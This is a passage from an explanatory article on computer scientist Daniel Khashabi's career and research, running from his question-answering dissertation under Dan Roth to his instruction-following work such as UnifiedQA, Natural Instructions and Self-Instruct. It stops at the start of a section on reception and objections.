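# Daniel Khashabi: career and research from the University of Pennsylvania to Johns Hopkins

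## Who is Daniel Khashabi, and how did he reach Johns Hopkins?

Daniel Khashabi is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the use of computers to process human language. He has been an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore since the autumn of 2022. He earned his undergraduate degree in Tehran and did his doctoral research under Dan Roth at the University of Illinois and the University of Pennsylvania. He then spent three years at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit in Seattle. Over that time, his research shifted from programs that answer school science questions to language models that follow written instructions.

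The goal of both is natural language understanding, which means getting a computer to interpret a text much as a person would. Roth's laboratory aims to build programs that read text and will eventually communicate with people as people do (Cognitive Computation Group, *Research Overview*, 2019–2020). Khashabi writes in his doctoral dissertation, *Reasoning-Driven Question-Answering for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), that two features of language make this hard. A string of words can have several meanings (ambiguity), and a single meaning can be worded in many ways (variability). A program that only matches words will confuse a river bank with a savings bank and miss that "tool" and "instrument" can name the same object.

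Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers look for tasks that seem to require it. Khashabi chose question answering, in which a program answers questions asked in ordinary language. *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge* (Khashabi, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example: which characteristic helps a fox find food, its sense of smell, thick fur, long tail or pointed teeth? The answer is easy to mark, but a correct one is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time and a program may pick "smell" only because that word often appears near "food".

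A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to score and compare systems. The benchmark in the 2016 paper consisted of every multiple-choice question without a diagram from six years of New York State's fourth-grade science exams. Benchmarks make progress easy to measure, but Khashabi warns in his dissertation that a fixed dataset usually gives a biased estimate of that progress.

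A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand questions with their answers, to improve it at that kind of task. The 2016 system did not rely on a language model, but the first course Khashabi taught at Johns Hopkins was about language models.

### Tehran, and an early paper on images

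Khashabi earned his undergraduate degree at Amirkabir University of Technology (Tehran Polytechnic), according to the speaker biography in *Leave No Question Behind!*, a notice for a talk he gave at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI). The biography has no dates. In his dissertation, he thanks his undergraduate adviser, Hamid Sheikhzadeh Nadjar, for encouraging him to work on important problems.

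One of Khashabi's early publications is about image processing rather than language. A digital camera records incomplete colour information at each point of a picture, and software has to fill in the rest, a step called demosaicing. In *Joint Demosaicing and Denoising via Learned Nonparametric Random Fields* (2014), Khashabi, Sebastian Nowozin, Jeremy Jancsary and Andrew Fitzgibbon used machine learning to demosaic images and remove noise at the same time. They also released a public set of test images so that others could compare methods. Microsoft Research lists the paper among its publications.

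Khashabi's X profile lists Microsoft Research among his past affiliations. Together with the joint paper, this makes it very likely that he spent time there, probably in or before 2014. Neither source includes a job title or date. A student internship would fit, but that is a guess.

The image paper also helps explain why Khashabi thanks Roth in his dissertation for trusting him when he had only a basic grasp of the main problems in natural language. He adds that catching up took a while.

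### One doctorate, two universities

Roth was well established when Khashabi joined his group. In his curriculum vitae, Roth (2024) lists a 1995 Harvard doctorate under the theorist Leslie Valiant, with a dissertation on "Learning in Order to Reason", and twenty years on the Illinois faculty from 1997. His group had entered question-answering systems in a public evaluation as early as 2001. In 2004, he and Wen-tau Yih published a method for treating language tasks as linear programming problems. A form of that method, integer linear programming, was central to Khashabi's early systems. It finds the best set of yes-or-no choices under a linear score and linear constraints.

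Khashabi credits his adviser, Roth, with insisting on long-term progress over "easy" wins, and says this pushed him to think differently from popular trends.

Khashabi's later biographies mention only Penn, but he began his doctorate at the University of Illinois. *Natural Language Understanding with Common Sense Reasoning*, a set of workshop slides from July 2015, lists Roth's affiliation as Illinois and includes Khashabi among his collaborators (Roth, 2015). In April 2016, Khashabi and colleagues listed University of Illinois addresses for him and Roth.

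Roth moved to Penn in May 2017. *Learning What is Essential in Questions* (Khashabi, Khot and colleagues, 2017) appeared three months later. It lists Penn addresses for Khashabi and Roth, but according to a footnote, they did most of the work while still at Illinois. Khashabi then turned the research from both papers into chapters of his Penn dissertation. He thanks friends at both universities in the acknowledgements.

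The footnote strongly suggests that he began his doctoral research at Illinois and followed his adviser to Penn, though an author's address doesn't prove enrolment and the papers don't include the year he started. Mark Sammons, a research scientist who had been with Roth since 2004, also stayed in the group through the move, until June 2018. Snigdha Chaturvedi was a postdoctoral researcher there from July 2016 to July 2018. Khashabi thanks both of them as collaborators, along with Vivek Srikumar, Christos Christodoulopoulos, Chen-Tse Tsai and others from the group.

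Penn awarded Khashabi a PhD in 2019. In *Thanks to politics, I am mourning at graduation*, a guest column in Penn's student newspaper on 16 May, Khashabi (2019) wrote as a member of the class that would graduate a few days later. The university library's record for the dissertation lists Roth as adviser and four other committee members: Penn professors Mitch Marcus, Zachary Ives and Chris Callison-Burch, and Ashish Sabharwal of AI2. The dissertation's three parts present systems for answering questions, new and harder datasets, and a mathematical study of the limits of reasoning over language.

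### The Allen Institute, before and after the PhD

Sabharwal's seat on the committee was part of a much longer association with AI2. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen created the institute, and Khashabi remembers him in the dissertation as someone who changed both the field and Khashabi's own life. Roth joined AI2's scientific board in 2014 and received two research awards from the institute, $300,000 for 2014–2017 and $80,000 for 2017–2018. The title of the smaller award, on language understanding, question answering and reasoning from text, nearly describes Khashabi's thesis. Roth does not say which students the money supported.

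Khashabi writes that AI2 provided resources without hesitation whenever he needed them, including computing, engineering help and credits for crowdsourcing, which means paying many people online to do small tasks. Crowdsourcing credits can determine which studies are feasible for a doctoral student in this field. To learn which words in a science question matter, Khashabi and colleagues had five online workers mark up each of 2,223 questions, which produced 19,380 annotated words and phrases. In a second experiment, they asked workers to answer questions with some of the words blanked out. Their paper does not identify who paid the workers, but the data went into AI2's public repository.

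AI2 was in practice Khashabi's second research home during his doctorate. He singles out Sabharwal and Tushar Khot, both researchers there, for their constant guidance and says they listened to his ideas "almost on a weekly basis". The 2016 paper had six authors, four of them from AI2 (Khot, Sabharwal, Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni). The 2017 paper had four, including Khot and Sabharwal.

On 2 August 2019 Khashabi announced his next job, posting that he was excited about "[re]joining" AI2. The brackets could refer to an earlier internship or to the years of collaboration.

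He was now a postdoctoral researcher, meaning someone with a recent PhD in a fixed-term research post. His biography on the conference-video site Underline, *Daniel Khashabi*, gives that title, while ISI lists the same job as "Young Investigator" at AI2.

His role changed during these years. Underline lists nine different papers among his recorded talks from this time. Khashabi is first author of three, Khot of two, and Kelvin Luu, Swaroop Mishra, Jieyu Zhao and Mor Geva of one each. In this field the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work, so the list suggests that Khashabi was already helping to steer other people's projects. Geva's paper, a 2021 benchmark of questions whose reasoning steps are left unstated, also had Roth and Khot among its authors, so his collaboration with them continued after his PhD.

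Hannaneh Hajishirzi of the University of Washington, also in Seattle, was a newer collaborator who worked with Khashabi and Mishra on instructions written in plain language. Khashabi's X profile lists the university's language-processing group among his past affiliations. UnifiedQA, a single model for several kinds of question, dates from the same period. So does the turn towards instruction-following that led to Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model generates the instruction data used to fine-tune it.

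### Johns Hopkins, and a change of co-authors

On 9 May 2022 Khashabi announced that he would join Johns Hopkins in the autumn as an assistant professor of computer science. By 28 September he was teaching his first course there, on "self-supervised" models, which learn from raw text without human labels, and had posted its reading list. ScholarLink's *Dr. Daniel Khashabi*, a directory entry and so a weaker source than his own posts, also lists him as a member of Johns Hopkins's Center for Language and Speech Processing and its Data Science and AI Institute.

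The move brought him new co-authors. His author page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers, gives a rough measure of the change. It runs to 2025 and shows how many papers he has written with each colleague.

| Co-author | Papers with Khashabi in the Anthology | Main connection |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Roth | 13 | Doctoral adviser, Illinois and Penn |
| Tushar Khot | 11 | AI2, during and after the PhD |
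| Ashish Sabharwal | 10 | AI2, during and after the PhD |
| Benjamin Van Durme | 10 | Johns Hopkins |
| Jingyu Zhang | 9 | Johns Hopkins |
| Hannaneh Hajishirzi | 8 | University of Washington, AI2 years |

Roth is still narrowly at the top six years after Khashabi's doctorate ended, with the two AI2 researchers who advised Khashabi as a student close behind. A paper can count in more than one row. For example, the 2017 paper on essential words adds one each to the totals for Roth, Khot and Sabharwal.

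Within about three years of arriving in Baltimore, Khashabi was publishing with an almost entirely different set of people. Of the 13 papers listed for 2025, Van Durme co-wrote seven and Zhang co-wrote six, three of them as first author. Those papers make up well over half of what either has written with Khashabi in the archive. Roth, Khot, Sabharwal and Hajishirzi are on none of the 13.

These counts cover only papers in the Anthology, and much of his work appears elsewhere. The bibliographic site CSAuthors lists at least 126 items by him from 2011 to 2025, including preprints, which are drafts that researchers post before or instead of formal publication. The 2014 image paper came out in an engineering journal, so the Anthology's figures don't count his collaboration on it with Microsoft co-authors. The table also understates the importance of anyone who works with him mainly on papers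 for general machine-learning conferences.

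## What did his doctoral work on question answering show?

In his 2019 dissertation, Khashabi argued that programs would answer questions better if they could reason over world knowledge and abstractions of language. An abstraction is a simplified record of what a text means, such as who bought what, that stays the same however the sentence is worded. He also argued that harder but realistic question sets would expose the weaknesses of existing methods.

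In his doctoral work, Khashabi built reasoning systems that beat earlier ones and answered many questions that word matching missed, but they worked well only when they had to link two or three facts. He and his co-authors then proved, for a simplified model of language, that long chains of reasoning become unreliable.

He chose this approach partly because he was dissatisfied with the alternatives. In a talk abstract on the Stanford natural language processing group's website, Khashabi wrote that existing systems had a very shallow understanding of text and generalised poorly. He suspected that researchers were treating reading as just another machine-learning problem and neglecting logic and knowledge representation.

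### TableILP and the longest day

TableILP, the first system, stores its knowledge in tables with short phrases in the cells. Researchers built 65 tables, with about 5,000 rows, partly by hand. Four more tables hold about 2,600 rows that software extracted from text.

Khashabi's main example is a question from New York's fourth-grade science exam about whether the longest period of daylight in New York State occurs in June, March, December or September. The answer comes from combining four rows from different tables, because no single row contains it.

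| What the table relates | Row that helps |
|---|---|
| Place and country | New York State, USA |
| Country and hemisphere | United States, Northern |
| Orbital event, day length and night length | Summer solstice, long, short |
| Hemisphere, orbital event and month | North, summer solstice, June |

The program first picks the seven tables that best match the question and the 20 most relevant rows in each. It then builds a graph, a network whose points are question words, answer options, table cells and column headings. A line joins two points with similar meanings, such as "USA" and "United States", and has a similarity score between 0 and 1. Cells in the same row also count as connected, because a row expresses one fact.

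To answer the question, the program looks for the part of this graph that best connects the question to one option. Khashabi and colleagues call that part a support graph. Every point and line has a variable that equals 1 if the support graph includes it and 0 if not. This turns the search into an integer linear programming problem:

maximise w·x, subject to Ax ≤ b

Here x is the list of yes-or-no variables and w is the list of their weights. Strong matches raise the total weight, and each extra row lowers it. The inequalities Ax ≤ b encode the rules. For example, the graph must contain exactly one answer option, and no question word may match too many cells. A general-purpose solver then finds the allowed combination with the highest total weight.

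For the daylight question, one chain links New York State to the United States and then to the northern hemisphere. A second links "longest" to the long day at the summer solstice, and both chains meet in the row for June. December appears in that table only with the southern hemisphere or the winter solstice, so no December row connects to both chains.

Khashabi tested TableILP on 129 exam questions that its developers had not seen.

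| System | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Earlier reasoning system, using weighted logical rules | 47.5 |
| Search engine using TableILP's own tables as sentences | 51.2 |
| Search engine using a large collection of text | 58.5 |
| Word co-occurrence in web pages | 60.7 |
| TableILP | 61.5 |
| TableILP, search and co-occurrence combined | 69.0 |

With so few questions, a difference had to reach about nine points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. TableILP clearly beat the earlier reasoning system and the search engine that had the same tables, but its lead over the other two methods could easily be due to chance.

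The better evidence for reasoning is that TableILP made different mistakes from the co-occurrence method. It correctly answered 27 of the 50 questions that the co-occurrence method got wrong, while guessing would have gotten about 12 right. This explains why the combined system did best.

Khashabi also replaced the wrong options with words that often appear in web results for the question. The options for the daylight question then became "eastern", "history", "years" and June, which makes it easier for a person. The co-occurrence method's score fell by a third and the search engine's by a fifth, while TableILP's fell by 12%.

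TableILP typically did less chaining than the daylight example suggests. On average, it used 2.3 rows from 1.3 tables, so it usually combined several rows of one table, as with a question about what sleet, rain, snow and hail are all forms of. The score fell to 51.0% when Khashabi limited the system to a single row, so combining rows still mattered.

Another weakness was that TableILP's tables probably fitted the practice questions too closely. The system scored 85.0% on the practice questions that researchers had used to design the tables, but 23.5 points lower on the unseen test. The two word-matching methods dropped by only 12 or 13 points.

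### From tables to ordinary text

SemanticILP, the second system, draws its knowledge from ordinary text. It first runs existing language tools over the question, the answer options and the text. One tool identifies who did what to whom, and another identifies which phrases refer to the same person or thing. Others interpret commas and prepositions. The system turns their output into graphs and searches for the best support graph, much as TableILP does.

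Khashabi illustrates this with an example from football news. A text says that Morata, "the recent acquisition by Chelsea", will start tomorrow, and the question is whom Chelsea purchased. The comma links Morata to the acquisition, "by" links the acquisition to Chelsea, and a similarity score links "acquisition" to "purchase". BiDAF, a neural network trained on more than 100,000 reading questions, wrongly answered Neymar, whose name appeared near the word "purchased" elsewhere in the text.

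*Question Answering as Global Reasoning over Semantic Abstractions*, the 2018 paper on SemanticILP, acknowledges a gift from AI2 and a contract with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The table compares SemanticILP's scores with those of the best competing system on each question set.

| Question set | SemanticILP (%) | Best competitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New York science exams, grade 4 | 67.6 | 61.4 |
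| Larger science set, grade 4 | 59.7 | 57.4 |
| New York science exams, grade 8 | 66.0 | 64.2 |
| Larger science set, grade 8 | 55.9 | 52.8 |
| Biology passages | 67.9 | 68.1 |

SemanticILP led on all four science sets, and no competitor came second on all of them. But its leads were small. The largest, 6.2 points on 129 questions, was below the nine-point threshold Khashabi used for TableILP.

On biology questions, which had only two options each, SemanticILP roughly matched a specialised system whose developers had marked up biological events in the training texts, and it did so without needing such markup. This is good evidence for Khashabi's narrower claim that general language tools can help when there are few questions to train on.

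The system missed information that the text only implied, and errors in the language tools led to wrong answers. More text helped only up to about 12 to 15 sentences, after which irrelevant material lowered the score.

### Which words in a question matter

Both systems could also rely on the wrong part of a question. On an exam question about how animals usually respond to a sudden drop in temperature, TableILP matched only the word "animals" and did not choose the correct answer, shivering.

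The annotated set of 2,223 questions was meant to fix this. Workers marked a word as essential if changing it would change what the question meant, and they marked fewer than a third of the words. The experiment with blanked-out words confirmed that the essential ones mattered. When the most essential words, 12% of the total, were blanked out, people felt unable to answer 51% of the questions. When 80% of the less important words were blanked out instead, people could still attempt 65%.

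The team then trained a program to rank words by importance. Its mean average precision, which measures how consistently a ranking puts essential words above the rest, was 90%. That was only slightly better than the 87% reached by a method based solely on word co-occurrence.

Limiting the search engine to essential words raised its score by 1.2 and 1.7 points on two ordinary question sets, and by 5 points on the set with distracting wrong answers, where such help should matter most. The researchers tested TableILP with the rankings on only 12 questions, all of which it had previously failed despite having the necessary facts, and it got five right. Khashabi later judged that the ranking program relied on too many shallow clues and did not handle tricky questions well.

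### Two harder benchmarks

The second part of the dissertation moves from building systems to testing them. Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) introduced the first benchmark in this part, MultiRC, in *Looking Beyond the Surface*. Each question requires information from several sentences of a paragraph. In one example, a reader has to work out that a stalker is named Timothy and that he is the man a woman hit earlier in the story.

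The researchers built the set in four steps, using paid online workers:

1. Five workers read each paragraph and wrote questions that no single sentence could answer.
2. Workers saw each question with just one of the relevant sentences at a time. The researchers removed the question from the multi-sentence set if most workers thought one sentence was enough.
3. Three workers wrote correct and incorrect answers for each remaining question.
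4. Three more checks per question looked for errors and confirmed which answers were correct.

The second step was necessary. When the researchers applied it to about 60 supposedly multi-sentence questions from an older benchmark, roughly half required reading only one sentence.

MultiRC has 5,825 multi-sentence questions about 871 paragraphs, which come from seven kinds of source, including news, fiction and school science books. A question can have any number of correct options, so a program has to judge each option separately instead of picking the most likely one.

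The scores use F1, which combines the share of chosen answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that were chosen, on a scale up to 100. The published abstract of *Looking Beyond the Surface* gives a human score of 88.1 on part of the dataset. In the dissertation, Khashabi reports human scores of 86.4 on the development questions and 84.3 on the test questions. The best program in his table used a simple statistical model of word overlap and scored 66.7 on the test questions, where random choice scored 47.1. He also adapted SemanticILP to MultiRC, but the table doesn't include its score.

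The second benchmark tests common sense about time. Khashabi calls it TacoQA in the dissertation, but it appeared in print as MCTACO. Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) presented it in *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*, a title that gives an example of the knowledge the questions require. The questions cover how long events last, how often and in what order they happen, when they usually happen, and whether a situation persists.

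The dissertation version has 1,893 questions and 13,225 question-answer pairs. The researchers kept an answer only if all four workers agreed on whether it was likely.

The best system used BERT, a language model from 2018, and converted times to sensible units, so that "30 months" became "2.5 years". It reached an F1 of 69.9, against 87.1 for a person. The gap was much wider on a stricter measure, which requires judging every answer to a question correctly. The system scored 42.7% on that measure and the person 75.8%. The human figures come from one expert who answered 100 questions, so they are only a rough guide to what people can do.

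Changing the units alone raised BERT's F1 by almost four points. Khashabi took this as a sign that the model could associate words well, such as "sunrise" with "morning", but understood time poorly. All these scores date from 2018 and 2019, so they don't show how current language models would do.

### Why long chains of reasoning fail

Systems such as TableILP answer questions by linking one fact to the next. Other researchers had found that accuracy often fell after two or three steps. In the last part of the dissertation, Khashabi asks whether better programs could avoid this drop or whether there is a more basic limit.

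His mathematical model has two graphs. The meaning graph contains concepts and the relations between them, without errors or gaps. A program has no access to this graph and has to work from the symbol graph, whose points are words. A later version of the work, *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections* (Khashabi, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues, 2019), calls the symbol graph the linguistic graph.

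A random process creates the symbol graph from the meaning graph. Each concept becomes several words, because language has synonyms. The process also drops some true relations, because texts leave things out, and adds some false ones, because texts contain mistakes. The program can check whether two words mean the same thing, but it sometimes errs, such as by confusing "bat" the animal with "bat" the sports equipment.

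The task is simple. Given two words, the program has to decide whether their concepts are d steps apart in the meaning graph or not connected at all. Let n be the number of concepts, λ the number of words for each concept, and q the chance that two unrelated words look connected. The researchers proved three results:

- If q and d are small enough, a program can succeed simply by checking whether there is a short path between the words.
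- If q is at least c/(λn), for a constant c above 1, and d is at least on the order of log n, this method fails because almost every pair of words appears connected.
- If q is greater than c log n/(λn), for a positive constant c, and d is greater than log n, no algorithm that sees only the symbol graph can reliably tell the two cases apart once n is large enough.

Even a tiny amount of noise can cause failure. There are λn words, so if each pair has a c/(λn) chance of a false link, each word gets about c false links on average. These links act as shortcuts across the whole graph, much as a few distant friendships can connect strangers through a short chain of acquaintances. Once almost every pair of words has a short path between them, the program can't use such a path as evidence of a real connection.

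The researchers illustrated this with 2,855 items from a film database and three words for each. In that example, the threshold in the second result was about one false link per 10,000 possible pairs. Above that rate, a very short path connected almost every pair of words.

Khashabi and colleagues concluded from this that attempts to reason over very long chains were unlikely to succeed unless the basic methods changed. They recommended using richer representations of meaning, which reduce confusion between words, and filling in missing facts beforehand, which reduces the number of steps.

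The theorems don't go as far as that conclusion. They don't produce the two-or-three-step limit seen in practice, since the natural logarithm of n is about 8 for the film data. They also don't cover a wide middle range of noise and distance. The framework can apply to neural networks as well as hand-built systems, but a network that interprets words more accurately has a lower q and may avoid the conditions for failure. The results are a reason for caution about noisy links, but they don't set a fixed limit on how far a machine can reason.

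Khashabi was dissatisfied with the model and wrote in his dissertation that its assumptions might not hold up over time, including the random way it creates the symbol graph and its use of connections to represent reasoning. The model also leaves out conditional reasoning and the direction of relations.

### What happened to the hand-built systems

TableILP had some influence at first. AI2 added it to its science question-answering project, where it improved results, and other researchers used a similar design to reason over facts that software had extracted from text.

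By the time he finished the dissertation, however, Khashabi thought he had underestimated how hard it was to extract reliable abstractions from text. The tools made mistakes and transferred poorly to new subjects, and their errors compounded during reasoning. In practice, the approach worked well for one or two reasoning steps and sometimes three. He suspected that people would remember the two benchmarks longer than the rest of the dissertation.

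He also credited most of the field's recent progress to models such as BERT, which learn from large amounts of ordinary text. He expected them to keep improving but doubted they would ever be enough on their own, and hoped to combine them with separate reasoning algorithms.

His later work relied more on the language model itself for reasoning. *RATIONALYST*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, describes a model trained on about 79,000 short explanations, most taken from existing text with little human help. The model supervises the steps of an answer and raised average accuracy by 3.9% across seven reasoning benchmarks. The paper shares his dissertation's aim of making reasoning steps explicit, but uses training instead of tables and hand-written rules.

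## How did he move from question answering to models that follow instructions?

Khashabi moved from question answering to instruction-following models through three projects between 2020 and 2022, starting while he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute. UnifiedQA used one language model for several question formats that had usually needed separate models. Natural Instructions tested whether a written description of a task could replace training examples for it. Self-Instruct then had a language model generate nearly all of the descriptions and examples, so people had to write only 175 tasks. None of the three projects uses the tables and solvers of his doctoral systems.

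### One model for four question formats

Researchers often designed question-answering models for a single format, so a model built for multiple-choice questions could not take a yes/no question. In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) worked with four formats and argued that such divisions were artificial, because the reasoning a question requires does not depend on the form of the answer.

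| Format | Example question | Form of the answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | At what speed did the turbine operate? | Exact words from a paragraph | 16,000 rpm |
| Abstractive | What does a drink from Narcissus's spring cause the drinker to do? | New wording, based on a paragraph | Fall in love with themselves |
| Multiple choice | What does photosynthesis produce that helps plants grow? | One of the listed options | Sugar |
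| Yes/no | Was America the first country to have a president? | "Yes" or "no" | No |

UnifiedQA turns all of them into plain text. The question comes first, then any answer options, then any paragraph, with a line-break marker between the parts. For the photosynthesis question, the model receives the question, a line-break marker and the text "(A) water (B) oxygen (C) protein (D) sugar", and has to produce the word "sugar". The input has no label for the format, so the model has to infer it from the content.

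Khashabi and colleagues started with T5, a Google language model that takes in text and produces text. Its largest version has 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They fine-tuned T5 on eight datasets that covered all four formats, drawing about equally from each so that the larger datasets did not dominate the training.

In a pilot study with a small version of T5, Khashabi and his colleagues had tested whether training on one question format helps with another. A model trained on one set of yes/no questions scored 51.3% on an altered version of that set. Adding extractive questions to the training raised the score to 59.4%. Other gains were often smaller, but in nearly every case at least one dataset from another format helped.

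According to the paper's abstract, UnifiedQA performed well across 19 datasets and matched eight models that each specialised in one dataset. It also did well on 12 datasets it was not trained on. When the researchers fine-tuned it on individual datasets, it set new best scores on 10 of them.

On the 12 unseen datasets, UnifiedQA averaged 60.7, while the best model trained on a single format averaged 45.8. That gap exaggerates the benefit of mixing formats, since a model trained only to copy phrases from a paragraph will do badly on yes/no questions. UnifiedQA beat every single-format model on nine of the 12 datasets, but by less than three points on eight of those nine. On yes/no questions from MultiRC, Khashabi's own benchmark, it scored 59.9, against 91.7 for a model trained only on yes/no questions. The results are therefore better evidence that one model can cover four formats with little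 loss of performance than that training on each format helps much with the others.

*UnifiedQA-v2* (Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi, 2022) reports that the original UnifiedQA scored 91.2% on the biology passages where SemanticILP, from his doctoral work, had scored 67.9%, even though UnifiedQA had not been trained on them.

The second version used 20 training datasets instead of eight. It improved average scores by roughly one to four points, depending on the model's size and whether the test datasets were new to it. For the largest model, the gain was 0.8 points on familiar datasets and 3.0 on unfamiliar ones. Khashabi and his co-authors did not know whether these gains showed progress in understanding or "mere memorizing of common questions" that exploited weak evaluation methods. They also hoped for question-answering models that could accept a definition of the expected answer, and pointed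 to a project on written instructions that two of them had already begun.

### Task descriptions in place of training examples

UnifiedQA could handle new questions, but only within question answering. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model trained on some tasks could do a different kind of task after reading a description of it. Swaroop Mishra of Arizona State University, the first author, did the work as an intern at AI2. Hannaneh Hajishirzi was the last author, as she had been on UnifiedQA. The paper appeared in 2022 at ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

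Researchers who pay online workers to create a dataset have to give them detailed instructions. Mishra and colleagues used such instructions as task descriptions, obtaining them from the creators of nine datasets. Three of the nine came from Khashabi's doctoral years: the essential-words data, MultiRC and MCTACO.

Khashabi and his coauthors split each set of instructions into its smallest self-contained steps. The instructions for MCTACO alone had 19 steps. One resulting task was to write a question that requires knowing how long an event lasts. The finished dataset, Natural Instructions, had 61 tasks and 193,000 instances, each pairing an input with its correct output.

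Each description has a title, a one-sentence prompt, a full definition, things to avoid, points to emphasise, and good and bad examples with explanations. To check that the descriptions made sense, the team gave people 240 instances from 12 tasks, and they got more than 96% right.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned BART, a language model with 140 million parameters, on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12. Fine-tuning a language model on many tasks described in words, so that it follows new instructions, is called instruction tuning. They scored the outputs from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an output shares, in the same order, with a reference answer.

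| Model | Average ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned without instructions | 13 |
| GPT-3 with instructions, not fine-tuned | 24 |
| BART, fine-tuned with instructions | 32 |
| Separate BART models trained on each task (estimated upper bound) | 66 |

Instructions raised BART's score by 19 points, which the paper gives as 19%, but left it 34 points below the estimated upper bound. The score without instructions was bound to be low, because the model had to guess the task from the input alone. With instructions, BART's results on new tasks improved as the researchers added training tasks, whereas extra tasks made no real difference without them. This is better evidence than the 19-point gain that BART used the instructions.

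The benefit depended on the kind of task. With full instructions, scores on classification tasks, in which the model picks from a fixed set of labels, rose from 0 to 52, while scores on verification tasks stayed at 7.

BART's win over GPT-3, a model more than 1,000 times larger, depended on examples of bad answers in the instructions. These examples lowered both models' scores, but GPT-3's much more. When Mishra and colleagues removed them, GPT-3's score rose to 44 and BART's only to 35.

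### From 61 tasks to 1,616

Since more tasks had led to better results, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the dataset to 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Yizhong Wang of the University of Washington and Mishra shared first authorship, and Khashabi, affiliated with Johns Hopkins, was last author.

The tasks came from 88 contributors, including researchers who answered a public call and students in a course at Arizona State. One or two other contributors reviewed each task, usually over four to six rounds. Online workers then looked for unclear wording in the English instructions.

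The team used the collection to train Tk-Instruct, a model based on T5, and tested it on 119 English tasks of types it had not trained on. Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 on ROUGE-L, against an estimated upper bound of 74.3. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, scored 52.1 despite having 16 times as many parameters. Tk-Instruct had an advantage because its training instructions had the same layout as those in the test.

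In a further experiment, adding examples beyond 64 per task stopped helping, but adding tasks kept raising the score. Progress in such models therefore depended on the supply of different tasks, which people still had to write and review.

### How Self-Instruct works

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tried to remove this bottleneck by having a language model generate the tasks. They used GPT-3 without instruction tuning. Their method depends on in-context learning, a model's ability to do a task from examples in its input, without further training. Given a numbered list of tasks, GPT-3 can continue it.

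1. **Seed tasks.** The researchers and their lab colleagues wrote 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one example.
2. **New instructions.** A program picks eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier, and GPT-3 continues the list.
3. **Task type.** GPT-3 labels each new instruction as classification or not, using 31 labelled examples as a guide.
4. **Inputs and outputs.** For most tasks, GPT-3 generates an input and then the matching output. For classification, it generates the label first and then an input to fit it.
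5. **Filtering.** The program rejects an instruction if its ROUGE-L overlap with any existing one is 0.7 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, or if it contains words such as "image" or "graph". It also removes repeated examples and any that give different outputs for the same input. The remaining tasks join the pool, and the cycle starts again.
6. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train GPT-3 on the collected data, so that it learns to produce the output from the instruction and input.

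For classification tasks, GPT-3 needs to generate the label before the input, because otherwise its inputs tend to fit one label. For example, when it generated inputs first for a task about detecting grammar errors, most of the sentences were grammatical.

One generated instruction asks for the length of a word and its number of vowels. Because the possible answers do not form a short list of labels, GPT-3 generated the input first, the word "hello", and then the output, a length of 5 and 2 vowels. The instruction, input and output are all correct. During fine-tuning, the model receives the instruction and "hello" as input and learns to produce the two numbers.

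The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. Generating them cost about $600 at OpenAI's prices in December 2022, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on them cost another $338.

### How much GPT-3 improved

On the test tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, fine-tuning raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score from 6.8 to 39.9. This nearly matched the score of InstructGPT-001, an early OpenAI model trained on human-written answers.

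Most of that gain probably came from abilities that GPT-3 already had. In the tests for *Super-NaturalInstructions*, plain GPT-3 scored 45.0 when its input included a definition and two worked examples. In the Self-Instruct test, it received an instruction without examples. Fine-tuning on its own output seems to have taught GPT-3 to respond without needing examples, which is useful to anyone who wants to type a request and get an answer.

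The researchers also wrote 252 new instructions to test the models on tasks closer to everyday use. These covered subjects such as email, entertainment and programming, and included requests to plan a road trip and draft a questionnaire for hotel guests. Two of the researchers graded the responses without knowing which model had produced them. When answers with minor flaws were counted as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model came within five percentage points of InstructGPT-001. It clearly beat versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public instruction datasets, including *Super-NaturalInstructions*.

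The graders agreed well on which answers were acceptable, but the people who designed the method also wrote and graded the test, so this is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation. OpenAI's newer models, InstructGPT-002 and 003, performed better still.

### Who led the work

Wang and colleagues, including Khashabi, first posted Self-Instruct in December 2022, during Khashabi's first months in Baltimore, and published it at ACL in July 2023. Both versions give his affiliation as Johns Hopkins, though he may have done some of the work before he moved there.

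Self-Instruct, led by Wang, is best understood as a late product of Khashabi's Seattle collaborations. Khashabi is the only author who lists Johns Hopkins. Wang, Hajishirzi, Alisa Liu and Noah Smith were at the University of Washington, and Hajishirzi and Smith were also at AI2. Yeganeh Kordi, the second author, was at Tehran Polytechnic, where Khashabi had been an undergraduate, and had also worked with him on the second version of UnifiedQA.

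| Project | First author | Khashabi's position | Hajishirzi's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | Khashabi | First | Last |
| Natural Instructions | Mishra | Second | Last |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Wang and Mishra, jointly | Last | Second to last |
| Self-Instruct | Wang | Second to last | Last |

In this field, senior researchers who guide a project are usually listed last on the paper. Khashabi moved from leading the experiments to that kind of role within about two years, while Hajishirzi held it throughout. Mishra and Wang led the work on instructions.

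### Reception and objections

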